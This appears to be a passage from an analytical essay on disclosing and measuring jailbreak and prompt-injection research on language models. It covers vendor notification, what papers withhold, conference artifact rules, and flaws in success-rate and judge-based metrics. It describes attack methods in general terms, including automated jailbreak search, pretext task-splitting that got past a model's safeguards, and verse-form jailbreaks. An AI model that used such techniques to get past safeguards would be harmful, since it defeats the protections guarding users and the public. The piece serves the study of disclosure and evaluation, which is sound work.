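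Publication therefore seems to increase attacks, but by less than the headline figure suggests. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked, so even the corrected estimate depends on a small number of events.

The honeypot data also support the point that attackers learn from patches. The first attack came after 16 days on average for flaws the vendor had patched, compared with 40 days for flaws that were public but unpatched. When a patch revealed a previously secret flaw, attacks rose sharply and then declined.

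*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack on any given day was higher. But the total volume of attacks didn't change, according to a course summary from Temple University. Attackers exploited the flaws earlier, and the flaws stopped being useful to them sooner. This result favours restraint if defenders need months to install a fix, but it is nearly neutral if they need days.

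Defenders often need months to respond. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study that tracked exploitation and patching over 15 months and found attackers ahead for about nine of them and defenders for six. This is partly because some companies can't or don't install a patch before they are attacked, no matter when it is released.

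Figures from the security company Rapid7 suggest that defenders now have less time. Rapid7 (2023) found that attackers had exploited 56 percent of 50 flaws within seven days of disclosure, though it chose those flaws because they were notable. Rapid7 (2026) measured how long high and critical severity flaws took to go from publication to listing in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in a year, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. Some of that drop could come from CISA listing flaws faster. Defenders also have more to do. Another Rapid7 report (2026) counted 8,539 high and critical disclosures in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier.

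On the other hand, attackers use very little of what researchers publish. In 2025, they exploited 146 of about 18,100 newly disclosed high and critical flaws, or 0.8 percent, according to Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026). They preferred a few kinds of flaw that work reliably, and often didn't need a flaw at all. In 43.9 percent of the incidents that Rapid7 investigated, attackers got in through accounts without proper multi-factor authentication, an extra check beyond the password. An attack paper probably has to offer something easier or more reliable than existing methods before criminals take notice.

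Part of the honeypot paper's theory helps apply these results to AI. Suppose an attacker strikes k computers at random, a share n of them run the flawed software, and a share θ of those are protected by the patch. He can then expect k × n × (1 − θ) successes. For example, if he strikes 1,000 computers, and 20 percent have the flaw and half of those have the patch, he can expect 100 successes. In software, θ rises slowly because thousands of companies each have to install the patch. The developer of a hosted chatbot can raise θ from zero to one in a single step if the fix works, but θ stays at zero permanently on an attacker's own copy of an open-weight model.

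The evidence that software defenders are slow has little bearing on hosted chatbots, where the main uncertainty is how well the fix works. It is more relevant to products that other businesses have built on an open-weight model, because each business has to add its own protection.

### Has anyone misused a published jailbreak?

Nobody appears to have run an equivalent of the honeypot study for AI models, counting attacks before and after a paper comes out. The closest evidence concerns jailbreaks shared online. For *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 131 communities that shared such prompts, and 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts had an attack success rate of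 95 percent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

Hobbyists were evidently producing effective jailbreaks without much help from academic papers, which supports the argument that attackers would get the knowledge anyway. But the same study weakens the argument that publicity gets flaws fixed. The oldest prompt was on the web, where anyone at OpenAI could have found it, and months of exposure had not made it useless, so posting a prompt on a forum is clearly a poor substitute for reporting it.

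Criminals and spies do misuse chatbots. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist who used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations. In November it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a legitimate security firm. That kind of pretext is centuries old, and attackers don't need a research paper to think of it. Rapid7's 2026 brief describes a similar pattern in ordinary crime, where attackers used generative AI to scale up phishing, refine scripts and speed up ransomware operations.

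None of these accounts links an offence to a published attack paper. There is no evidence that such papers cause misuse, but few people are in a position to look for it, so its absence doesn't prove that publishing is safe. Criminals have no reason to say where they got a prompt, and they may have found it on a forum after someone else took it from a paper. Developers have the best records. They could search their logs for the distinctive text of a published attack and count how often it appeared before and after publication. They could also separate researchers repeating the experiment from people who actually wanted what they asked for. Until a developer publishes such a study, estimates of the harm will rely on analogies with software.

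### Attacks that protect people

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that the attacker may be a protester hiding from a police camera. A defence that makes a face-recognition system more robust works equally well against a masked demonstrator and a masked bank robber, because the system can't distinguish between them.

Several kinds of attack can be used to protect people or to investigate a system. Altering a photograph so that software can't detect the faces in it lets a photographer publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people there. An attack that reveals whether a particular picture was in a system's training data could help someone decide whether to sue the company. Extracting information from a lender's secret credit model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it discriminates by race or gender. A developer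 who blocks attacks that extract information may protect people's privacy, but also prevents this kind of investigation.

Hardening a system can also lead to more surveillance. Albert and colleagues imagine dissidents who wear masks, and a state that responds with software able to recognise partly covered faces. The dissidents then wear clothing designed to confuse the software, and the state defends its system with a newly released robustness toolkit. When the dissidents switch to special glasses, the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead. This scenario is invented and isn't evidence, and Albert and colleagues admit that it may seem far-fetched. But it shows that Shevlane and Dafoe's question leaves open whether the people defending the system deserve to win.

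Coordinated disclosure usually assumes that defenders deserve protection. If a researcher finds a pattern that hides faces from a police system and tells the vendor first, the vendor can remove the protection before protesters ever hear of it. If she publishes immediately, protesters can use the pattern for a while, but so can bank robbers, and the vendor will read the paper too. Neither choice is clearly better, but she should at least find out who uses the system, and on whom, before deciding whom to tell. The same concern applies to a jailbreak of a chatbot that a government has ordered to avoid political subjects. It matters much less for a jailbreak that extracts weapon-making instructions, because hardly anyone's rights depend on getting them.

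Albert and colleagues argue that vendors share the responsibility and should refuse to help customers harden systems against people resisting abuse. They base this proposal on efforts to restrain the spyware industry, but concede that voluntary rules have not reliably stopped abuses there.

Few researchers seem to consider any of this. For *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), Albert, Delano and colleagues read the 91 papers on attacks and defences at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference that had just begun to require a broader-impact statement with each paper. Of the 88 papers with a statement, 62 treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Only 11 clearly did not, and the other 15 gave no basis for judging. Thirty-eight of the statements presented attackers as bad and defenders as good, while eight rejected that view.

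The statements also contained little about the harm that publication might do. Of the 88, 23 mentioned security harms, most often the worry that somebody would use a published attack. Another 43 mentioned no negative effects, and 58 mostly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Only five discussed the ethics of carrying out the research. Authors wrote these statements to satisfy a new rule, so they may have thought more about the subject than they wrote down. The readers also had a view of their own to defend, though at least two of them coded each paper and they settled disagreements by discussion. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of these authors had weighed the benefits of their attacks against the risks.

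Later work has tried to turn the criticism into a research programme. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) defines a field that uses attacks to prevent harm or enable beneficial applications, provided they don't introduce new kinds of harm to society. That condition is hard to meet for a published attack, because its author can't choose who uses it.

### What researchers can do before publishing

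Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group that brings together companies, universities and civil-society organisations, wanted researchers to face these questions earlier. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report more in their papers, including what is new, why they did the work, what might follow from it and how much computing power it took.
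- They should make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
- Heads of research should review possible consequences early in a project.
- They should commend researchers who identify harmful consequences.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review.
- They should also set up a separate review process for papers, based on risk.

The first recommendation is particularly useful for attack papers. Partnership on AI holds that a researcher's responsibility to think about consequences grows with the size of the contribution. A paper that makes an old jailbreak slightly more efficient helps attackers little, while a new method that works on every leading model may help them a lot. Readers can't judge the risk if researchers exaggerate the novelty to impress reviewers or play it down to avoid an ethics discussion.

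A team that reviews the risks at the start of a project can arrange to tell the developer, or can design an experiment around harmless requests. If it waits until the paper is finished, it has fewer choices and a deadline to meet. The white paper also lists ways its own advice could go wrong, including that review might give people a false sense of security, discourage open inquiry or cause resentment if institutions handle it badly.

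None of the six recommendations specifies whether a researcher should publish a given attack. When Partnership on AI consulted the field, it found wide disagreement on this question. Some researchers considered scientific progress their only concern, while others felt responsible but were unsure what to do. Conferences can't settle the question by themselves either. Many researchers post papers and code online without waiting for peer review, so anyone who wanted the code may already have it by the time a reviewer raises a concern.

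## How much of an attack do authors release, and what do they hold back?

Researchers who post attacks online before peer review largely decide for themselves what to release. They usually explain the decision in a short ethics or disclosure statement near the end of the paper. These statements are worth checking against the rest of the paper, because the reasons often fit badly with what the researchers report earlier.

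### Precedents from 2023 and 2024

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated way of finding jailbreaks for chat models. Before publication, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, though they don't say how long before. They released the code and wrote that it was important to disclose the research "in full". They argued that the method was simple to implement, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would have found it. Because people were already sharing plenty of hand-written jailbreaks, they also argued that the extra harm would be small for the time being, but they expected the risk to grow once models began to act on their own.

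Even in this release, the paper shows only fragments of the attack text, to reduce harm, though an appendix has complete transcripts of the models' answers. Anyone able to run the code could produce new attack text, so the omission mainly stopped people who couldn't run it. This limit is sensible if unskilled attackers are the main worry.

Attackers gained something from the paper's publication, and the claim that similar methods already existed is only partly right. In the paper's own comparison, the new method made a model produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, against 25 for the best earlier method and none for two others. The method's components were old, but an automated attack that worked this well was new, and the paper discusses why nobody had built one before.

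Three of the four 2026 papers discussed below use AdvBench, the set of harmful test requests that Zou and colleagues released with their attack code. The requests are much less dangerous than the code, however, and the team could have released them alone.

Because the companies had been warned, Zou and colleagues expected the printed examples to stop working, but they doubted whether anyone could fix the underlying problem.

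Later in 2023 another group, led by Milad Nasr, observed a full 90-day embargo before publishing its attack on ChatGPT. According to the group's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Nasr noticed on July 11, while working on a different paper, that ChatGPT behaved strangely when given a certain kind of prompt. On July 31 the group found that some of the resulting text matched a public dataset, which meant that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data. The group sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28. It also sent early drafts to the makers of the public models it had studied, including Meta's LLaMA and Mistral.

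After the embargo the group held back very little. The post contains the working prompt and links to a complete transcript, and the paper prints 100 of the longest passages the model had memorised. OpenAI had had three months to respond by then, but the post explains why an embargo of that length could not solve the problem. A company can easily block one prompt with a filter or by training the model to refuse it, but the vulnerability is that the model has memorised part of its training data, which a different prompt might also extract.

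Security Affairs, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI took only the easy step of blocking the prompt. The report is weak evidence, because the researchers' post describes how OpenAI could block the prompt but not what the company did.

This case also shows a gap in coordinated disclosure, which usually gives advance notice only to developers. One of the model's answers contained a real email address and phone number, whose owner had as much at stake as OpenAI.

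In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* how to recover the last layer of a hosted model's parameters by sending it ordinary queries. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting that layer from any of its models, then checked the results with the company and deleted the data. They also notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't, in case a variation of the attack would work there. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

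The paper explains the method in detail but, at OpenAI's request, omits the hidden dimension that the researchers recovered for gpt-3.5-turbo. A model's hidden dimension is the width of its internal layers, and it often gives a clue to the model's total size. The paper does report it for two small, less important OpenAI models, as 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also chose not to extract gpt-3.5-turbo's whole last layer, although they estimated that this would cost less than $2,000.

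Leaving out the number was more a courtesy than a safeguard, because the paper reported that finding it cost less than $200. Keeping it secret depended on the changes to the interface. The weakness lay in what the interface returned to users, which OpenAI could restrict without retraining anything. Private notice therefore did more good here than it could for memorised data or jailbreaks.

Few researchers could copy the whole procedure. Most of this team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI. A student with no contacts at either company might have waited a long time for permission.

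### Four choices from 2026

These precedents produced little agreement among the 2026 papers. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines published jailbreaks into new ones. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) presents a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically, and tests it on 36 models. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tests a form of prompt injection on commercial AI agents. *ADVERSA* (Harry Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a study of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, withholds its exact prompts.

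| Paper | Did developers hear first? | What is public? | What is held back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, four companies | Code and jailbreak templates | The models' answers, which reviewers can see |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | No | Code, attack strategies and starting prompts | Most of the jailbreaks found, which affected developers can request |
| *ADVERSA* | No | Code, scores and a model trained to write attacks | Attack prompts, which researchers can request, and two of the five test requests |
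| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Only some, if any | Overall success rates and general examples | Dataset, attack generator and details for each product, with access for vetted researchers |

These four papers show that telling developers and limiting the release are separate decisions. Wang and colleagues told the most companies and also published ready-made templates, while Owiredu-Ashley told nobody and kept his prompts private. Four papers are too few to show how common each choice is.

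A "yes" in the table can also mean less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues sent technical reports to the safety teams of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026. The paper came out in June, so the companies had well over 90 days. But the researchers describe the process as still under way and mention no fix or reply. They also tested a Llama model but don't list Meta among the companies they told. Meta could have used the report when it trained the next version.

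Szczepaniak and colleagues came closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure, but they published their paper before they had finished notifying vendors. They promise to withhold the dataset, the generator and the details for each product until every affected vendor has been notified and has had the standard time to respond. The paper names nine commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and reports that the attack succeeded in 43 to 83 percent of trials. It also describes how the attack works in general and prints illustrative examples.

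Some of those companies may therefore have learned of the problem from the paper. Project Zero also announces flaws before vendors fix them, but it always tells the vendor first and leaves out the mechanism. The researchers could have contacted the makers of the nine products before publishing, which shouldn't have taken long.

### "The weakness is already known"

Both papers whose authors told no developer justify this by saying that the weakness was not new. That can be a good reason to publish, but it is a much weaker reason not to tell the developer, because it holds only if the developer already knows that this attack gets past the safeguards on this version of its model.

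In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley explains that his successful prompts used widely known pretexts that were not specific to any company's model. He saw no new technical vulnerability and so nothing to report. Yet he withholds the exact wording because it might give attackers "operational uplift". These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the wording would help an attacker who already knows the general pretext, it would also help the developer.

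His results also suggest that the companies had something to learn. Four of his 15 conversations with their current flagship models ended in a jailbreak, and in three of those the model complied fully with the first message. A developer may know that a kind of pretext sometimes works without knowing that its newest model complies immediately. If a weakness has been in the literature for years and can still be exploited, nobody has fixed it, which is a reason to report it.

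The study's small size would have been a better excuse for not sending the transcripts. Owiredu-Ashley ran one conversation for each pairing of model and request, and he warns against treating any result as a stable property of a model. As Cattell and colleagues argued, a useful report on a model flaw has to show a pattern, and four transcripts barely show one. Still, sending them would have taken an afternoon at most.

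Alotaibi and Ahmed can't use this excuse, because they report success on all 36 of their models. To their credit, they say plainly that they told no vendor and give three reasons.

They point out that all their test requests came from public benchmarks, which the vendors already use. But a benchmark contains the harmful requests, not the jailbreaks that get models to answer them. A company that sees its model refuse a request for malware doesn't learn which prompt would have made it comply.

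They also say that their attack strategies came from published work, which they cite. But elsewhere in the paper they report that the program often finds "novel combinations" that weren't in its library, and that these expose weaknesses which are hard to predict from the separate strategies. They promise to notify vendors in future whenever their results include previously unreported attack structures, although by their own account these results already include some.

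Their last reason is that they haven't published the full collection of jailbreaks. Withholding it makes publication safer, but it also makes notifying vendors more important, because vendors can't get the collection from the paper. Alotaibi and Ahmed offer to send any affected vendor the jailbreaks for its models, along with the model versions, dates and settings needed to repeat the tests. A good report would contain exactly this information, but a vendor has to come across the paper before it can ask for it.

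*REPRO* also reports that jailbreaks that worked on an older version of a model often worked on its successors with little change, although the researchers didn't measure how often. The companies either hadn't heard of these jailbreaks or couldn't stop them. Reporting a jailbreak to the company would help mainly in the first case, and an outsider usually can't tell which case applies.

Researchers can believe that a weakness is already known and still report it. Zou and colleagues argued that their method was close to existing ones, but they still told four companies about it. Szczepaniak and colleagues defend their planned release partly because people have already demonstrated this kind of attack in the wild, but they also set out to notify every vendor. In both cases the argument affected only how much they published.

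If a researcher keeps quiet because she wrongly assumes a developer knows about a weakness, users stay exposed for longer, whereas an unnecessary report takes the developer little time to read. She doesn't always need to delay the paper, and a few days' notice is probably enough when the weakness really is familiar.

### What does keeping the prompts back achieve?

All four papers withhold something and present this as a way to prevent misuse. How much misuse this prevents depends on what an attacker can do with the material they release.

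In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed withhold most of the jailbreaks they found but release the program that found them, and they say people can use it to generate their own. The program runs on one consumer graphics card. In most of their experiments, it started from jailbreaks that had worked on earlier requests. Someone who downloads the program doesn't get that collection, so withholding it might slow an attacker down.

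But the researchers also ran the program without its stored jailbreaks, to see what each of its parts contributed. It still succeeded on 50 of 50 requests to one model and 49 of 50 to another. The median search took three rounds after the starting one. At the default settings, the starting round uses 24 queries and each later round uses 21, so a typical search needed 24 + 3 × 21 = 87 queries. Both models were fairly old, and newer ones may take more work. Even so, withholding the stored jailbreaks does very little to protect an attacker's victims if he can rebuild them this easily. The researchers advertise that an engineer needs no special training to use the program.

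Owiredu-Ashley similarly withholds a small number of prompts but lists among his releases a model that can write more. He trained this large open-weight model because ordinary chat models refuse to write attacks. In his early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of such requests. However, he ran his model on four data-centre graphics processors, which most people don't own, and it sometimes refused to write an attack or strayed from its task.

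Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful requests in their templates with placeholders and call the result "desensitized". But the templates still contain the jailbreak, and an attacker already knows what he wants to ask. Their public files also include a standard set of harmful requests and a demonstration script that runs once the user enters a key for a model.

The researchers released their templates but encrypted the models' answers and gave the password only to reviewers. This keeps offensive text away from casual readers, but anyone with the templates can try to get new answers. The researchers argue that defenders need the templates to see which combinations get past current filters. That is true of the developers, but the researchers were already in contact with four of them and could have sent the templates privately.

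Szczepaniak and colleagues are the most consistent, because they withhold the generator as well as the prompts. They will share the generator with vetted researchers who request it for defensive research. A skilled attacker could probably build a rough substitute from the general description, but an unskilled one would struggle. They don't specify who does the vetting, what counts as a good reason or whether applicants can appeal. They also restrict their attack detector in the same way, so a small company that wants to protect itself has to apply for the defence too.

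Sharing on request works only as long as someone answers the requests. Owiredu-Ashley is an independent researcher, and the contact for *REPRO* is the corresponding author. Either might change jobs or lose interest. Access would be more likely to last if a university library or similar institution kept the files and handled the requests.

### The poems nobody could read

Withholding prompts also makes a result harder to believe. In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answer harmful requests written as verse. They tried 20 hand-written poems on 25 models and reported an average attack success rate of 62 percent. They withheld the poems for safety and printed a harmless example to show the form.

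Critics objected that nobody else could check the finding. Without the poems and the answers, readers can't tell from the average whether each poem still asked for something dangerous, whether the answers would have helped anyone, or whether a few very effective poems account for most of the successes.

The researchers also used a model to turn 1,200 harmful requests from MLCommons into verse, and these succeeded about 43 percent of the time. Outsiders could still test the general idea by writing their own poems. If these work, the finding becomes more believable, but failure proves little, because the new poems may be worse or the developers may have changed their models since. Independent tests can therefore support a withheld result much more easily than they can refute it, so readers should be cautious about surprising claims.

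It is also unclear how much danger withholding the private poems prevented. An attacker can learn what to try from the title alone. The automatic poems show roughly what they could achieve without literary skill. The gap between 43 and 62 percent is only a rough guide to what the private poems would add, because the two sets contained different requests.

The researchers could have answered most of the criticism without publishing the poems. A few experts with no stake in the result could have read the poems and a sample of the answers in confidence, then reported whether they agreed with the verdicts.

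### When a conference expects everything to be public

Security conferences have started to organise this kind of confidential check, though for a different reason. They want authors to share their code and data so that others can repeat the work without rebuilding it. When a paper describes an attack, sharing rules can pressure its authors to release something dangerous.

USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, required authors to share datasets, scripts, programs and source code for its 2026 security symposium, according to its *Ethics and open science policy*. In its call for artifacts, USENIX warned that it would reject even accepted papers if the authors kept their artifacts private without a satisfactory reason. Authors had to give that reason when they submitted the paper, according to the *Submission instructions*, and the reviewers decided whether it was good enough.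 Authors who promised artifacts but failed the availability check lost their place at the conference.

The current rules, for the August 2027 symposium, are less strict. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), revised on July 7, encourages authors to release whatever others need to evaluate their paper's main contributions. Every paper must have an appendix that either describes the artifacts and how to get them or explains why the authors can't provide them. The call allows for artifacts that can't be public because of, for example, licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied or "adversarial risk", which would naturally cover a working jailbreak.

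At USENIX, an author who cites adversarial risk as a reason to keep artifacts private normally still has to show them to the reviewers. She submits everything and marks what will stay private. Only the committee members assigned to her paper may look at the artifacts, and they must keep them confidential. If she can't submit something, for example because of a non-disclosure agreement, she has to explain why. USENIX then accepts the paper on condition that she publishes everything that can be public, and a separate committee checks that she has done so.

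In practice, the author makes the first decision and the reviewers can challenge it. The call doesn't define adversarial risk or say what happens if a reviewer thinks the author has withheld too much or too little. One group of reviewers might accept that prompts are dangerous but insist that the search program be released, while another might consider the program more dangerous. The evidence from *REPRO* favours the second view. It would help if USENIX asked authors to explain what an attacker could do with the artifacts they release, as well as why they are withholding the others.

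The papers discussed here could all follow these rules without much trouble. Owiredu-Ashley could show the reviewers his prompts, and Szczepaniak and colleagues could show them the generator while the vendors worked on a fix. Bisconti and colleagues could have submitted their poems for reviewers to compare with the models' answers. Openness and safety therefore conflict less than they first appear to, at least until the review is over.

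In confidential review, reviewers may use the private artifacts only to evaluate the paper, so they can't pass them on to someone who wants to test a new defence two years later. Other readers have to trust that a few busy people looked carefully. Confidential review can catch a false result, but it doesn't support the re-testing that exposed many weak defences. Authors who want to support re-testing have to offer some kind of access themselves.

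USENIX's rules on anonymous submission don't stop authors from telling vendors about a flaw while the paper is under review. Authors accepted in the first round can also ask USENIX to hold the paper until the symposium opens on August 11, 2027. Final versions in that round are due on January 14, so this could give a developer nearly seven more months before publication. The delay doesn't help if the authors have already posted the paper elsewhere, which USENIX also allows.

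A further risk of posting early is that a careless team could easily give away files it intended only for reviewers. USENIX asks authors to share artifacts with reviewers through anonymous links printed in the paper, so if they post the same version online, everyone gets the link. Wang and colleagues prepared their paper under the open-science policy of another security conference, ACM CCS, and the public version contains such a link. They meant the code and templates to be public, and they had encrypted the models' answers.

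Other conferences ask for less. IEEE S&P, another leading security meeting, only "strongly encouraged" authors to share artifacts from papers accepted for 2027. An author who doesn't want to show her prompts to anyone can submit there instead.

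## What does an aggregate success rate show, and what does it hide?

When researchers withhold their prompts, readers have little to judge an attack by except its success rate. One verified jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. But most papers use success rates to make comparisons, for instance to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats the old ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published rates often can't support these claims, because researchers calculate them in different ways and rely on judges that make different mistakes.

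### Per attempt or per request

Papers use "attack success rate" for two different measures. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, while the per-request rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Only the per-request rate rises as the researcher makes more attempts at each request.

Two systems can have the same success rate with one try per request but fail in different ways. For example, two hypothetical systems might be tested on the same 100 harmful requests. System A always gives a harmful answer to 10 of the requests and never to the other 90. System B gives a harmful answer to any request with probability 0.1 on each try. With one try per request, both score about 10 percent. After 20 independent tries per request, A still scores 10 percent, but B scores about 88 percent, because 1 − 0.9^20 = 0.878. A developer could fix A by working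 on ten requests, but a persistent attacker could get a harmful answer from B to almost any request.

Published comparisons have mixed the two definitions. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for the automated attack that Zou and colleagues had just published. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89 percent came from generating 392 answers per request and having a scoring model pick the most promising, while the 31 percent came from a single answer per request. A request with a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each try has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

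The new attack varied the settings that control how a model chooses its words. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the per-attempt rate stayed near 20 percent under almost all of these settings. The more random settings mainly spread the successes over more requests, making a system like A behave more like B. That raised the per-request rate without making a typical attempt more likely to work.

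They also sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Chu and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared 17 jailbreaks on the same model, and the best scored 88 percent while most scored below 60. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to cast doubt on how much the jailbreaks add. A paper that counts the best of many tries ought to report the success rate for the same number of tries without a jailbreak.

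Jailbreak templates, which an attacker can combine with any request, cause a similar confusion. If ten templates each work on a different ten of the 100 requests, an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on every request, so a paper could report 100 percent. The best single template succeeds on only 10 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the same label, "Top-1", for both calculations. A claim to have a universal jailbreak requires the single-template figure, measured on requests not used to choose the template.

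### When the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed that the judge is perfect. If it makes errors, the reported rate is on average t × r + f × (1 − r), where r is the true per-attempt success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes.

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 2 percent, and the judge catches 90 percent of successes but wrongly counts 5 percent of failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, it will count 18 of the 20 real successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The paper will report 67 successes, or 6.7 percent, and almost three-quarters of them will be mistakes. With this judge, the reported rate is too high for attacks that succeed less than a third of the time and too low for those that succeed more often.

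*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies to model judges a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Rearranging the formula above gives r = (reported rate − f) / (t − f). In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2 percent.

In practice the researcher has to estimate t and f by having people label a sample of answers, and when the true rate is low, a small mistake in f does a lot of damage. If she believes that f is 4 percent, the corrected rate comes out at 3.1 percent. If she believes that it is 6 percent, the corrected rate is 0.8 percent. Lee and colleagues therefore add a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. With p for the reported rate, n for the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of failures and successes that people have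 labelled, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the 95 percent interval around the corrected 2 percent runs from zero to about 7 percent. Nearly nine-tenths of that uncertainty comes from the middle term, the judge's false alarms, so the researcher should spend most of her labelling budget on failures. She would need to label about 1,800 failures to estimate the false-alarm rate f to within one percentage point.

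When successes are rare, she can save work by having people read only the 67 flagged answers. They would find the 18 real successes, and she could report a success rate of at least 1.8 percent, adding that the judge may have missed a few.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely, because the judge can make a mistake on each one. The figures below are for the same judge applied to systems A and B, assuming its mistakes are independent.

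| Tries per request | A, true rate | A, reported rate | B, true rate | B, reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 41% | 52% |
| 20 | 10% | 68% | 88% | 95% |

After 20 tries per request, judge errors can make a system that is safe on all 90 requests appear to fail on more than half of them. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes on the same kind of answer. But some attacks take thousands of samples per request, and at that scale even a very good judge will wrongly flag a safe answer.

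### How good are the judges?

Researchers have complained about judges for nearly as long as automated jailbreaks have existed. Rando and colleagues repeat a complaint from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, that judges count harmless answers as successes. StrongREJECT introduced its own judge, which has since turned out to need checking too.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the largest of these checks. Researchers ran five common attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and kept the answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People then scored 6,642 of them from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. Only 1,437 answers, or 22 percent, reached that level. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, but its counts are clear.)

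The researchers next tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, chosen so that half were harmful and guessing would score 50 percent. The judges did little better than guessing. One was right 45 percent of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58 percent on another's. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't help much.

The title overstates the result, though. One judge had already misjudged every harmless answer in the sample, so the other four were tested only on difficult ones. None had to recognise ordinary refusals, which are much easier to classify and make up most of what a judge is normally given. This probably explains why Chao and colleagues' best judge agreed with human experts so much more often. It also makes the new error rates unsuitable for the correction formula for a whole experiment.

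A judge's false alarms inflate some attacks' success rates more than others. One attack samples up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps whichever looks most harmful. In the researchers' main example, it had the highest success rate of the attacks compared before they corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. It had ranked first mostly because sampling so many answers gave the judge more chances to be wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

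Using several judges is a common precaution, and *ADVERSA* reports how well its three judges agreed. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 independently scored each answer from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (complete and usable help), making about 336 judgements over 15 conversations. A jailbreak required a median score of at least 4, and all three judges gave at least 4 in each of the four jailbreaks. Most of the disagreement was over whether an answer was a hard or a soft refusal. For example, when GPT-5.2 declined a request but acknowledged its stated purpose, Gemini scored the answer 2 and the other two judges scored it 1.

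That kind of disagreement doesn't change the success rate. But Owiredu-Ashley mentions several rounds in which a single judge would have reached a different verdict from the panel. Because nobody labelled the answers by hand, the study measured how often the judges agreed, not how accurate they were. The judges were also the three models under attack, so each scored its own answers, and 15 conversations are too few to show whether this biased the scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a reason to worry about panels in general, because on some requests its four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

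A judge's errors distort comparisons most when they differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50 percent and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. If the judge misses more successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second, the reported rates can be 46 and 60 percent. They also found that the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models in a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. One judge gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another gave 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

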